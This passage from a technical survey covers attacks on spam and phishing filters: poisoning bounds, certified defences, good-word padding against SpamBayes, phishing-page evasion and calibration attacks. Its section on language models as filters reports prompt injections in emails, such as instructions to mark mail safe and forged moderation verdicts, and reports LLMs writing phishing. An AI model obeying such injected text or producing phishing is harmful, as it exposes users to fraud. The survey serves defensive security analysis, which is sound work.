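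The proof uses two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose there are two unusual kinds of message, A and B. In the first situation, A is spam and makes up 1% of all spam, while B is legitimate and makes up 1% of legitimate mail. In the second, A and B swap roles. The learner starts with 10,000 genuine examples of spam and 10,000 of legitimate mail, so in the first situation it has 100 A's labeled spam and 100 B's labeled legitimate. The attacker adds 100 B's labeled spam and 100 A's labeled legitimate, which make up 0.99% of the resulting training data. In the second situation, the attacker swaps these labels. Either way, the learner sees 100 A's and 100 B's with each label, so it can only guess which kind is spam. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 1% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail.

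Collecting more data does not help, because the attacker's share stays the same. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that, even below the limit, the number of examples required grows at least in proportion to ε/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the noise rate and the limit. Halving that distance therefore quadruples this minimum. Kearns and Li also show that a rule that fits a large enough sample about as well as possible will meet the target if the bad share is below ε/4, or 0.25% in this example, although finding such a rule may take impractically long.

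This is a worst case because the attacker knows the true rule, the distribution of messages and the internal state of the algorithm, and the mail happens to contain a pair like A and B. The construction also needs some examples wrongly labelled as spam and others wrongly labelled as legitimate. Someone who can only send mail that staff then label as spam could corrupt the spam examples but not the legitimate ones. The bound means that having 99% clean training data does not by itself justify promising 99% accuracy under attack.

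In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that in smooth models with a well-defined optimum, the damage to overall performance generally grows with the square of the poison share, so removing nine tenths of the poison would remove 99% of the damage. Their own language-model training runs did not follow this rule. To explain this, they analyse heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the signal. In their simplified regression model, with a tail parameter of 4, the damage grows with the power 1.5 of the poison share if data are plentiful, and with the power 0.67 if the amount of data only keeps pace with the model's size. In the second case, removing nine tenths of the poison would cut the damage by less than a factor of five. These exponents can't be assumed to hold for a spam filter, but rare words matter in email too, so a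 company cannot assume that a little poison does negligible damage.

### Poison aimed at one message or one group

The attacker's task is easier still if only one message matters, such as a rival's bid. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who sees the training set and the target message, and can then change a share η of the training examples. The best achievable error depends on η and on d, the VC dimension of the set of possible rules. The VC dimension measures how flexible the set is by the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way.

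Earlier work showed that if some rule in the set is perfect, the best achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is the set's VC dimension and η is the fraction of training data the attacker controls. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that if no rule is perfect, the best achievable error exceeds the best rule's by about √(dη). With d = 10 and 0.1% poison, these figures are 1% and 10%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A linear filter that uses 10,000 words has a VC dimension of 10,001, so both figures reach 100% when the attacker controls one training message in 10,000. There is then no worst-case guarantee, though an actual filter may do much better.

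Randomness is necessary when no rule is perfect. A deterministic learner always produces the same filter from the same data, so if the evidence about a message is finely balanced, a small change in the data can change its label. An attacker who knows the correct label can make that change. With n training examples, chance alone shifts the balance by about √n examples, so controlling a similar number can be enough to force an error almost every time. For 10,000 messages, that is on the order of 100. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by choosing the rule at random, with better-fitting rules more likely, and show that an equally strong guarantee is possible even if the attacker sees the random choices in advance. SpamBayes is deterministic, so it does not have this protection.

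In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who wants errors on one group of inputs but not elsewhere. They prove that such attacks are impossible to prevent if the learner decides each group's label by majority, using only that group's training examples. The attacker adds copies of the smallest group's examples with the labels reversed, so nothing in the data distinguishes the genuine labels from the false ones. In their example, with 1,000 training items and a smallest group that makes up 1% of the population, 20 poisoned items are enough with a probability of more than 99%.

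Jagielski and colleagues point out two ways around the result. A real learner may share information between groups, and people can check a carefully labeled sample that includes the groups at risk. SpamBayes does share information, because a word's score depends on every message that contains it. The result is still a useful warning about rare words that appear mostly in one group, such as a competitor's product name. To use the second way, a company could keep a few verified messages from each important customer and supplier and run them through every newly trained filter.

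### Guarantees based on distance

Some defences come with a certificate, which is a proof that a particular prediction will not change under any attack below a certain size. For evasion, a popular method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority label. If the true share of noisy copies with that label is at least q, and there are two classes, the label cannot change as long as the attacker moves the input by less than

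R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.64. In practice the defender estimates q from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

The radius is a Euclidean distance, which makes some sense for images, where an attacker wants to keep every pixel close to its original value. The sender of an email doesn't need to keep changes that small. If a filter represents a message as a list with a one for each word present and a zero for each word absent, adding one word moves the message a distance of 1, already beyond the radius in the example. Adding 100 words moves it a distance of 10. To certify a radius of 10 at q = 0.9, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 7.8, far larger than the difference between a one and a zero.

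Distance also doesn't measure what matters to the reader. A spammer can put a thousand innocent words below an advertisement, or hide them, without changing the advertisement. Changing a single digit in a bank account number is a tiny edit with serious consequences. Certificates based on the number of changed features fit text somewhat better, but they still need a maximum number of changes, and email imposes no useful limit. A filter whose spam score can only rise when words are added would be guaranteed to withstand any amount of extra text. But it would have to ignore all evidence that a message is legitimate, and a spammer could still remove or disguise the incriminating words.

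### Guarantees based on the number of poisoned examples

Counting works better for poisoning, because a poisoned message counts as one example however long it is. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into partitions, train one model on each, and let the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a partition based only on its content, so adding an example affects only one model.

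Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a message is legitimate. Each poisoned example can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead by two. After 29 poisoned examples, the vote is still at least 51 to 49. After 30, it could be 50 to 50, and the message is then labeled legitimate only if the tie-breaking rule favors that label. Altering an existing example can affect two partitions, the one it leaves and the one it joins, so the vote can withstand only about half as many alterations.

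Partitioning lowers accuracy because each model sees so little data. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 1,200 partitions and reached 95.85% accuracy. For at least half of the test images, the predicted label was correct and certified against 448 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs, they used 50 partitions and reached 70.16% accuracy, and at least half of the predictions were correct and certified against only nine insertions or deletions.

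A word-counting filter may lose less accuracy than an image classifier does from splitting its training data, since SpamBayes can classify most mail after about 20 messages of each kind. A company with 10,000 training messages could train 100 filters on about 100 each. But many of those filters would have no training messages containing a particular customer's name, and an attacker can send 30 messages in a few minutes. The certificate also guarantees only that the label will match the one from clean training, which may have been wrong, and it gives no protection against evasion.

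Better versions of the voting method are unlikely to protect against far more poison. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger certificates by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction needs at least n examples, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of N can tolerate is at most proportional to N/n. If this unproved conjecture is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the underlying models learn from as few examples as possible. For a filter that needs at least 40 training messages and has 10,000, N/n is 250.

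A learner that abstains when uncertain can limit both its wrong answers and its abstentions on ordinary inputs, even if an attacker inserts any number of correctly labeled examples into its data stream. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty showed this in 2023 for cases where some rule available to the learner fits the data perfectly. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) extends their results to random label noise for one-dimensional thresholds.

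These guarantees treat abstaining on the attacker's examples as free, so an attacker could flood a mail filter's unsure folder without breaking them.

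## Experiments on getting past mail and phishing filters

### Good words against SpamBayes

In a good-word attack, a spammer adds words that are typical of legitimate mail. SpamBayes's formulas give the number of words needed to get past the filter. Suppose a spam message contains ten tokens that score 0.95 each, and the spammer adds words that score 0.05 each.

| Added words | I(E) | Label at the default thresholds |
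|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | spam |
| 4 | 0.81 | unsure |
| 10 | 0.50 | unsure |
| 20 | 0.30 | unsure |
| 25 | 0.14 | legitimate |
| 30 | 0.04 | legitimate |

The spammer needs to add only four words if the company delivers unsure mail to the inbox, but 25 if it moves unsure mail to a separate folder. The words must all be different, because SpamBayes ignores repeats of a token within a message, as Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains. POPFile, another filter of the time, counted repeats, which made it vulnerable to an attack with a single word. SpamBayes's limit of 150 tokens per message doesn't prevent the attack, because enough added words will push the spam's own tokens off the list if the added words have more extreme scores.

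The calculation assumes that the spammer knows which words score 0.05. Those scores depend on the company's private mail, so an outsider has to guess. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tested such guesses on SpamBayes. They trained it on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, took one very short spam that scored 1.0, and made 1,000 padded versions for each number of added words. With 50 common English words added, SpamBayes marked 984 of the 1,000 versions unsure. With 100 it labeled 943 legitimate, and with 200 it labeled all of them legitimate. With 200 random dictionary words instead, only 269 versions passed as legitimate.

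Training SpamBayes on the original spam made little difference. With 100 common words added, it still classed 735 versions as legitimate and the rest as unsure. But CRM114, the other filter in the test, caught every version, and the common words pushed its scores further towards spam. Wittel and Wu suggest the padding happened to contain sequences CRM114 had learned to associate with spam. A spammer who doesn't know which filter a company uses can't rely on good words. The test also used only one spam message, with so little text that the padding had few spam-like tokens to outweigh.

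*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) tested two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, a method that fits the weights of all the words together. The paper measured how many words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made the spam look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Words that are common in English worked, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that are common in English but rare in spam worked best. It took 112 of these to get past naive Bayes and 149 to get past maximum entropy, and a spammer could find them with public word lists and a collection of spam.

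These numbers are out of date, since the mail is from 2004. Both filters were also set to block 10% of the messages that users had labeled legitimate, far more than a company would accept. Attackers still use padding, and *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) notes that phishing emails routinely contain invisible text to evade detection.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. In their tests, good words chosen with the help of test messages cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 99.9%. After retraining on correctly labelled examples of the padded spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, the spammer in this experiment used the same list of 1,000 words before and after retraining, so the result shows only that a filter can recover from a list it has seen. The published figures also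 don't show whether the retrained filters blocked more legitimate mail.

### What feedback is worth

A spammer who can test messages on the filter needs far fewer words to get past it. Attackers who can't see inside a model may still be able to see its scores or labels, or practise on a substitute model.

Lowd and Meek's attack uses only the labels the filter assigns. It changes a legitimate message into a spam message word by word until the label flips. The last two versions differ by one word, so both are probably close to the threshold. A candidate word is good if adding it to the version barely labeled spam changes the label to legitimate. With about 3,100 test messages, the attack produced a list of good words, 59 of which were enough to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes. Ranking the words by strength took about 62,000 messages and reduced the number needed to 29. The maximum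 entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but nine well-chosen words were enough to get spam past it.

Scores are more useful than labels because they show whether a change has helped even when the label stays the same. In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) used scores to attack detectors of phishing web pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords or card numbers. They tried a set of changes one at a time and kept those that lowered the score. They tested three learning algorithms, each with two sets of features, on 100 phishing pages. At a setting that flagged 1% of legitimate pages, the six detectors caught between 72% and 97% of the phishing pages before the attack and none after about 30 queries per page.

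An attacker with a substitute model may not need to query the target at all. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, attacked the phishing page filter in Google's Chrome browser. Because the filter ran on the user's computer, they could compile their own copy of the browser and read the score for every page. They started with 305 phishing pages that the filter caught and got all of them through, even when they used only the scores. Most pages needed fewer than ten changes.

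They then tried the altered pages on TrafficLight, a product of the security company Bitdefender, without knowing how it worked. TrafficLight had caught only 32 of the 305 original pages. Up to 81% of the altered versions of those 32 pages got past it, depending on the method used to alter them.

| What the attacker uses | Experiment | Queries to the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Lowd and Meek | 0 | 112 to 149 added words get half of blocked spam through |
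| Labels | Lowd and Meek | about 3,100 to 4,300 | 20 to 59 words are enough |
| Labels, with words ranked by strength | Lowd and Meek | about 62,000 to 69,000 | 9 to 29 words are enough |
| Scores | Montaruli and colleagues | about 30 per page | No altered page is caught |
| A different filter as substitute | Lei and colleagues | 0 while altering the pages | Up to 81% of altered pages get through |

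The rows are only roughly comparable, because a spammer can reuse a list of good words for a whole campaign, while the 30 queries produce one altered page.

A small target justifies fewer test messages. Lowd and Meek think that 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Wittel and Wu point out that the sender could use an account inside the target organisation to learn what happened to each test. A tracking image in the message is less informative because it shows that something opened the message but not whether the filter had flagged it.

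A company's private mail filter, like a network intrusion detector, gives little feedback to outsiders who have no account on the company's mail system. A public webmail service gives more feedback because any spammer can sign up. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that continual retraining can weaken attacks on intrusion detectors even if the training data include no deliberate attacks.

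Companies can try to limit feedback by hiding or rounding scores. Rounding does little in the SpamBayes example. The first three added words bring the score to 0.9995, 0.98 and 0.92. Rounded to one decimal place, these become 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, so the attacker sees progress at the third word instead of the first. Hiding scores completely makes the search harder, but the attacker can still see the label change at the fourth word, when the message becomes unsure, and again at the twenty-fifth.

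Another possible defense is to make the filter give some wrong answers on purpose. Lowd and Meek doubt this would work, since an attacker can repeat each test and average the results, and ordinary users would suffer the extra errors.

The attack on Google's filter also undermines two of the recommendations that Marshall and colleagues made for Microsoft in 2019. One is a minimum delay between queries, which would not have slowed the researchers because they had their own copy of the filter. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that offline testing may leave no visible traffic. The other recommendation is to raise an alert when several classifiers give very different results for the same input. An altered page that fools both Google's filter and TrafficLight would not trigger an alert, because both would classify it as harmless.

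Lei and colleagues proposed a defence called Pelican, which compares the structure of a new page with that of recently detected phishing pages. It caught all 915 altered pages they tried, but they had designed those pages to beat Google's filter, not Pelican, so this was not an adaptive attack. Pelican also works only if the classifier has already caught a similar page. Google's filter had flagged only 305 of the 3,000 phishing sites they tested, and most of the others got past it unaltered.

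### Changes that leave the message working

In a feature-space attack, a researcher can change the numbers that a classifier receives in any way. A criminal needs a problem-space attack, which changes a real email or web page while keeping it useful for the crime. A feature-space result can exaggerate the danger if no real email or web page would produce the altered numbers.

An attacker cannot change features they don't control, such as the age of an established domain. Other changes would defeat the purpose of the attack, because a phishing page needs some way to collect the password and an advertisement has to tell the reader what is for sale. Lei and colleagues could remove many suspicious features but not others, such as the form itself. For one page, the features they could not remove kept the score at 0.93, and they needed 1,032 additions to bring it below the threshold of 0.5.

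Features can also depend on one another, so a change meant to make one look less suspicious can make another look more so. Montaruli and colleagues cite an earlier attack that added hidden links without querying the detector and made some pages look more malicious. Adding 50 such links cut one neural network's detection rate from 81% to 33%, but the rate for a random forest that also used web addresses fell only from 97% to 96%. Their own attack succeeded because they designed each change to target particular features without affecting what the page displays or does, then chose among the changes using the detector's scores.

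These requirements are weaker than they sound because a browser or mail program doesn't display everything it receives. Lei and colleagues compared screenshots of the original and altered pages and found that every pixel matched, even in one case where they had added 3,321 links and 554 images.

Visible changes to a phishing page have to fool people as well as the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots to 470 participants and asked them to judge whether each page was legitimate. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages that had got past a detector.

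| Phishing page | Participants' detection rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered with typing errors | 85% |
| Altered with extra images, a visible password or a new background | 50% to 56% |
| Real pages that had got past a commercial detector | 63% |

Typing errors therefore help the attacker get past the detector but reduce the number of victims. The other changes got past the detector without making people more suspicious. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people at work would probably notice less. The participants also couldn't check where a link led, because they saw screenshots.

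Marshall and colleagues recommend feature squeezing as a defence, which simplifies an input so that many slightly different versions become the same. If the model's outputs before and after simplification differ greatly, the input is probably an attack. A mail filter could, for example, convert disguised spellings of a drug's name to the normal one. But good words are already spelled normally, so simplification would probably leave them unchanged and the filter would misclassify the message both times. A useful test would let the attacker know the simplification rules and choose words accordingly.

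### The cost of evading a phishing detector

The number of changes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because changing a link takes minutes and building a domain's reputation takes weeks. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, March 2026) weights each change by effort. Its data describe 11,055 websites by 30 features, each rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Moving a surface feature one step towards legitimate counts as 1 unit of effort, or roughly a day's work at most. Moving an infrastructure feature, such as domain age or traffic, counts as 4 units a step.

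Researchers trained four kinds of model, which classified between 92.7% and 96.5% of websites correctly. They then took 300 phishing sites that all four models caught and searched for the changes that would get each site past each model with the least effort. The median effort was 2 units for every model, so the more accurate models were no harder to evade. Between 82% and 96% of the changes involved only three features. For one of the models, these were where the page's links point, its security certificate and where its forms send their data.

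An attacker who saw only the classifier's labels and had a limited number of queries did almost as well as this exhaustive search. Even with 50 queries, the share of sites that resisted an attack costing 2 units was at most eight percentage points higher than under the exhaustive search.

Allagan and colleagues next removed most of the easily changed features and trained the models on eight that mainly describe infrastructure. The median cost of evasion was still 2, because the eight included the certificate feature, which nearly every attack changed first. The models resisted evasion better only when the attacker was also unable to make infrastructure features look fully legitimate. Under that rule, 17% to 19% of sites could not get past the three tree-based models, but every site could still get past logistic regression. Using fewer features also lowered ordinary accuracy by five to six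 percentage points.

Allagan and colleagues support these results with a proof. If a share α of the detected sites can get through with one change at the lowest cost, then at least that share can be disguised for no more than that cost. They conclude that a better model can't help unless the features or their costs also change. The proof is weaker than that conclusion because α depends on the model, and a different model might let fewer sites through with one such change. The evidence that α is similar across models comes from four models and one old dataset.

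The prices are also the researchers' estimates, and doubling the price of surface changes doubles the median cost. The attack takes place in feature space, so nobody built the altered sites. However, a real attacker could also exploit flaws in how the detector reads a page, while the attacker in this study could only make suspicious features look better.

Replacing a suspicious certificate or link, as in this study, could still lower the score of a monotonic classifier, which Marshall and colleagues recommend as a defense against attackers who add innocent features.

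A monotonic version of SpamBayes would ignore every token that scores below 0.5. The spam in the table at the start of this section would then score 1.00 however many good words it contained. But some customers use words typical of spam. A genuine message with four tokens at 0.95 and twelve at 0.05 currently scores 0.10 and is delivered. Without the twelve, it would score 0.999 and go to the spam folder. The company would have to find out how much of its mail is like this before it adopted the defence.

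### Language models as filters

A large language model can classify an email by its meaning, so padding the email with words common in legitimate mail should have less effect. But the model can also follow instructions that a sender puts in the email.

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. The models' makers have since replaced all three with stronger ones. On 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. The researchers then selected phishing emails that all three had caught and used GPT-4o to rewrite them in polished business English. Of the 189 rewritten emails, GPT-4o missed 4.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% and Grok-3 missed none.

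They also inserted an instruction to classify the email as safe. When they added this instruction to 1,000 ordinary phishing emails, GPT-4o missed 4.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 1.3% and Grok-3 missed 12.3%. The models may have missed some of these even without the instruction, since the set was not limited to emails they had caught before.

A second test added six kinds of instruction or false claim to the 189 rewritten emails. GPT-4o then missed 1.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.9%, much less than with the rewriting alone. A crude instruction may have made these two models more likely to flag the emails. Grok-3's miss rate rose from zero to 1.6%.

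More carefully chosen false claims can work better. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested 18 kinds of attack on 100 phishing emails. Without any attack, an automated judge called Jev flagged 62 of the emails and missed the other 38. A forged verdict from an earlier moderation step got 24% of the flagged emails through, and a forged spam check that called the email legitimate got 10% through. Claims of authority, such as an administrator's approval, got only 3% to 5% through. These rates are imprecise because they are based on just 62 emails.

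The same attack can have very different effects on different models. Adding one sentence that described the email as a training example had no effect on Jev, but it got up to 28% of emails past the general language models in the test and 62% past Llama Guard 3, a model built specifically for safety checks. A company can't assume that a specialised model is safer, and should test the one it plans to use. It can also remove any fields containing the supposed result of an earlier check before the email reaches the model, unless its own systems added them.

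The company's own instructions to the model also affect whether it catches phishing. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that language models that handle email on their own can fail on more than 97% of phishing messages under the worst instructions the researchers found. The researchers had deliberately searched for these valid instructions, so the figure is not a typical failure rate. But someone who can edit the instructions can disable the filter, so a threat model should list the instructions as an asset.

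### AI-written mail and the skill it replaces

Attackers can also use language models to write or reword messages so that filters miss them. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites tests in which Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint (a commercial mail security product) detected substantially fewer messages after a language model reworded them. In an experiment cited in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% when ChatGPT wrote the spam. According to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), a phishing generator by Wang (2025) evaded enterprise filters 99% of the time in Wang's own test setup.

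Other results are better for the defender. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector trained only on older phishing and harmless mail. On 333 targeted phishing emails written by a language model, it reached an F1 score of 91%. F1 combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alerts that are correct. AI-written mail doesn't automatically defeat a filter trained on older mail, and results vary too much between filters for a threat model to rely on one figure.

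The obvious response is adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled examples of the attack to the training data. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* cites a phishing classifier whose F1 score rose from 86.2% to 91.7% after such training. As with Lowd and Meek's retraining, the harder test is to let the attacker try again on the improved model, since an attacker with a language model can produce new wordings as quickly as a company can collect the old ones.

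Several experiments measure how much skill an attacker still needs. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested language models that anyone can download and run without a provider's supervision. When asked for phishing emails, Mistral Small 24B produced usable results 85.5% of the time and Phi-3 did so 89% of the time. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), language models wrote emails based on people's public social media posts. The emails scored higher than real targeted phishing emails from an industry database, especially on personalisation, where the real ones scored only 8.6%.

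Building the fake website is harder. In *PhishGen* (2026), only 38.7% of the phishing sites that 14 models produced worked from start to finish, compared with 57.8% of 64 phishing kits that criminals had used. But three of the models did better than the kits, and the best, GPT-4.1, produced working sites 89.7% of the time.

A threat model should therefore no longer assume that an unskilled attacker writes badly or sends everyone the same text. Rewriting each message used to take time and a good command of the language, but a language model can now do it in seconds. The price list of Allagan and colleagues suggests that the things a language model can't provide remain expensive, such as an older domain or a way for an outsider to learn which test messages reached the inbox.

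### Making legitimate mail look like spam

The same SpamBayes arithmetic lets an attacker make a legitimate message look like spam. If the message has ten tokens that each score 0.05, adding four that each score 0.95 gets it labeled "unsure". Adding 30 such tokens raises its score to 0.96 and sends it to the spam folder.

An attacker can sometimes get such words into someone else's email. A customer's reply may quote the attacker's earlier message, and a website's contact form may put the attacker's text into an email from a trusted address. Scoring quoted text separately would prevent some of this harm, but spammers could then disguise their advertisements as quotations.

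Attackers can instead poison a filter's training data. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) describes an experiment in which poisoned training data made a filter block more legitimate mail. Marshall and colleagues give an example from outside email, in which trolls use certain words until a model bans those words, which shuts out users whose names match them.

A language model can block legitimate mail without any attack. When Hasan and colleagues tested models on a set of messages of which 10% were phishing, 16% to 66% of the emails the models flagged were legitimate, depending on the model and the prompt. They then translated 170 legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The average share flagged as phishing rose from 10.0% to 13.7% for GPT-4o, from 2.4% to 24.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 24.1% to 43.3% for Grok-3. The translation may have made some emails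 sound odd, so mail written by native speakers might be flagged less often. A company that receives mail in several languages should measure false alarms separately for each language.

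## Experiments on lowering a classifier's confidence

Organisations often act on a classifier's score as well as its label. A mail filter, for example, may block messages above one score, deliver those below another and send the rest to a person. A spammer can then avoid the block by lowering a message's score, even if spam is still the more likely class. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraudster whose fraud score at a bank falls from 99% to 60%. The bank's software still classifies the account as fraudulent, but someone has to review the case by hand because the score is too low for automatic action. Real phishing pages also appear among the cases that a commercial detector classifies with low confidence.

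Dang and colleagues argue that this damage is easy to miss. Developers would retrain or replace the model if its accuracy fell, but they keep using it when only its confidence falls. A daily count of low-confidence messages would reveal a large attack, but not one aimed at a handful of messages. The count would not identify the cause, since mislabeled training data also pulls scores towards the middle.

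A calibration attack distorts a model's confidence without changing the predicted label, meaning the class with the highest probability. A spam message whose score falls to 0.6 therefore keeps its label, although SpamBayes would mark it unsure.

### The objective and the search

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, carried out the first broad study of these attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv had shown in 2021 that an attacker could distort a model's uncertainty without changing its predictions. Obadinma and colleagues compared several forms of the attack and tested a range of defences. Their underconfidence attack looks for an altered input x̃ that minimises

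M(x̃) = p_k(x̃) − max p_j(x̃), taking the maximum over all classes j other than k

Here k is the class the model predicted for the original input, and p_k is the probability it gives that class. M is the gap in probability between the top class and the runner-up. If a model gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.20, the gap is 0.50. The attacker must keep k as the top class, and in the main experiments no pixel may change by more than a small fixed amount. With two classes the gap is 2p_k − 1, so the attacker pushes p_k towards 0.5.

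The attacker searches by trial and error. After recording the gap for the original image, the attacker makes a small change, sends the changed image to the model and reads the new probabilities. If the gap has narrowed and the top class is the same, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another. The search ends when the gap falls below 0.01 or the attacker runs out of attempts. This black-box version requires the model's scores but not the correct label. A white-box version uses the model's gradients to choose each change.

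### Results on images

Obadinma and colleagues attacked two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer. They used three sets of pictures: CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, Caltech-101, which contains photographs of objects, and a set of German traffic signs. These are the results of the black-box underconfidence attack:

| Images | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | Median queries |
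|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.465 | 43 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision Transformer | 0.935 | 0.882 | 0.404 | 62 |
| Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | 0.966 | 0.936 | 0.605 | 260 |
| Caltech-101 | Vision Transformer | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.536 | 274 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.591 | 103 |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.498 | 88 |

Accuracy is the same before and after the attack because the search rejects any change that alters the label. The experiment shows how far confidence can fall under that restriction and how few queries the attack needs.

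An attacker who only needs to get below a threshold can stop much sooner. For CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence, lowering the confidence by ten percentage points took a median of about six queries, while raising it by the same amount took 31. For traffic signs, the medians were 8 and 63. This asymmetry is bad for a filter that blocks only high-confidence detections, because an attacker can evade it by lowering confidence, which takes fewer queries.

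The attacker can also create the altered images using a model other than the target. Images altered to lower the Vision Transformer's confidence reduced ResNet-50's mean confidence from 0.92 to 0.78, or to 0.73 when the attacker used the transformer's gradients. This version of the attack does not guarantee that ResNet-50's label stays the same.

### Detectors, recalibration and adversarial training

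Detectors built for ordinary adversarial images did much worse on these attacks. Obadinma and colleagues measured them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-100, with black-box attacks on ResNet-50, the results were:

| Detector | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, underconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|
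| Local Intrinsic Dimensionality | 90.1% | 54.2% |
| Mahalanobis Distance | 99.8% | 90.2% |
| SpectralDefense | 100% | 70.5% |

The drop was smaller when the attacker used gradients on traffic signs, where all three detectors still scored between 89% and 95%. A company can't assume that a detector that catches evasion will also catch confidence reduction, but some detectors may still be worth testing.

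The defence experiments used a harsher attack, which lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. Obadinma and colleagues measured the damage by expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped predictions by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

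| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before attack | Calibration error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling is a common form of recalibration that divides a model's raw class scores by a constant. It improved calibration on clean images but did not protect against attack. Adversarial training helped somewhat but lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. It helped more on Caltech-101 and the traffic signs, where it held ResNet-50's calibration error under attack to 0.08 and 0.16, compared with about 0.4 for the undefended model.

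Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling as a defense against these attacks. It moves low confidence scores into a higher and narrower range. This works when the model is nearly always right, because low confidence is then usually a mistake. But a mail filter also gives low confidence scores to messages it really cannot judge. Compression scaling would raise those scores too, so fewer of these messages would reach a person.

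A more basic problem with using recalibration to protect a filter is that, if it leaves the messages in the same order, it has the same effect on routing as moving the thresholds. For example, if a two-class filter applies temperature scaling with a constant of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Blocking everything above 0.9 on the new scale is then the same as blocking everything above 0.988 on the old one. Recalibration can help a company choose sensible thresholds, but a spammer can still push a message across them with the same changes.

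### Networks of accounts

A calibration attack on a graph changes connections instead of pixels. In a payment network, for example, each node is an account and each edge is a transaction between two accounts. Dang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model's gradients and scores but can add or remove only edges that connect to the attacker's own node.

The older objective worked poorly here. One added edge can be enough to change the label, so many attacks ended before they had made any progress, mostly on nodes where the model's confidence was already only about 0.55. A small gap between the top two classes also doesn't guarantee low confidence. With three classes, the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have the same gap as 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, although the second model output is far less certain. Dang and colleagues therefore minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a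 uniform distribution:

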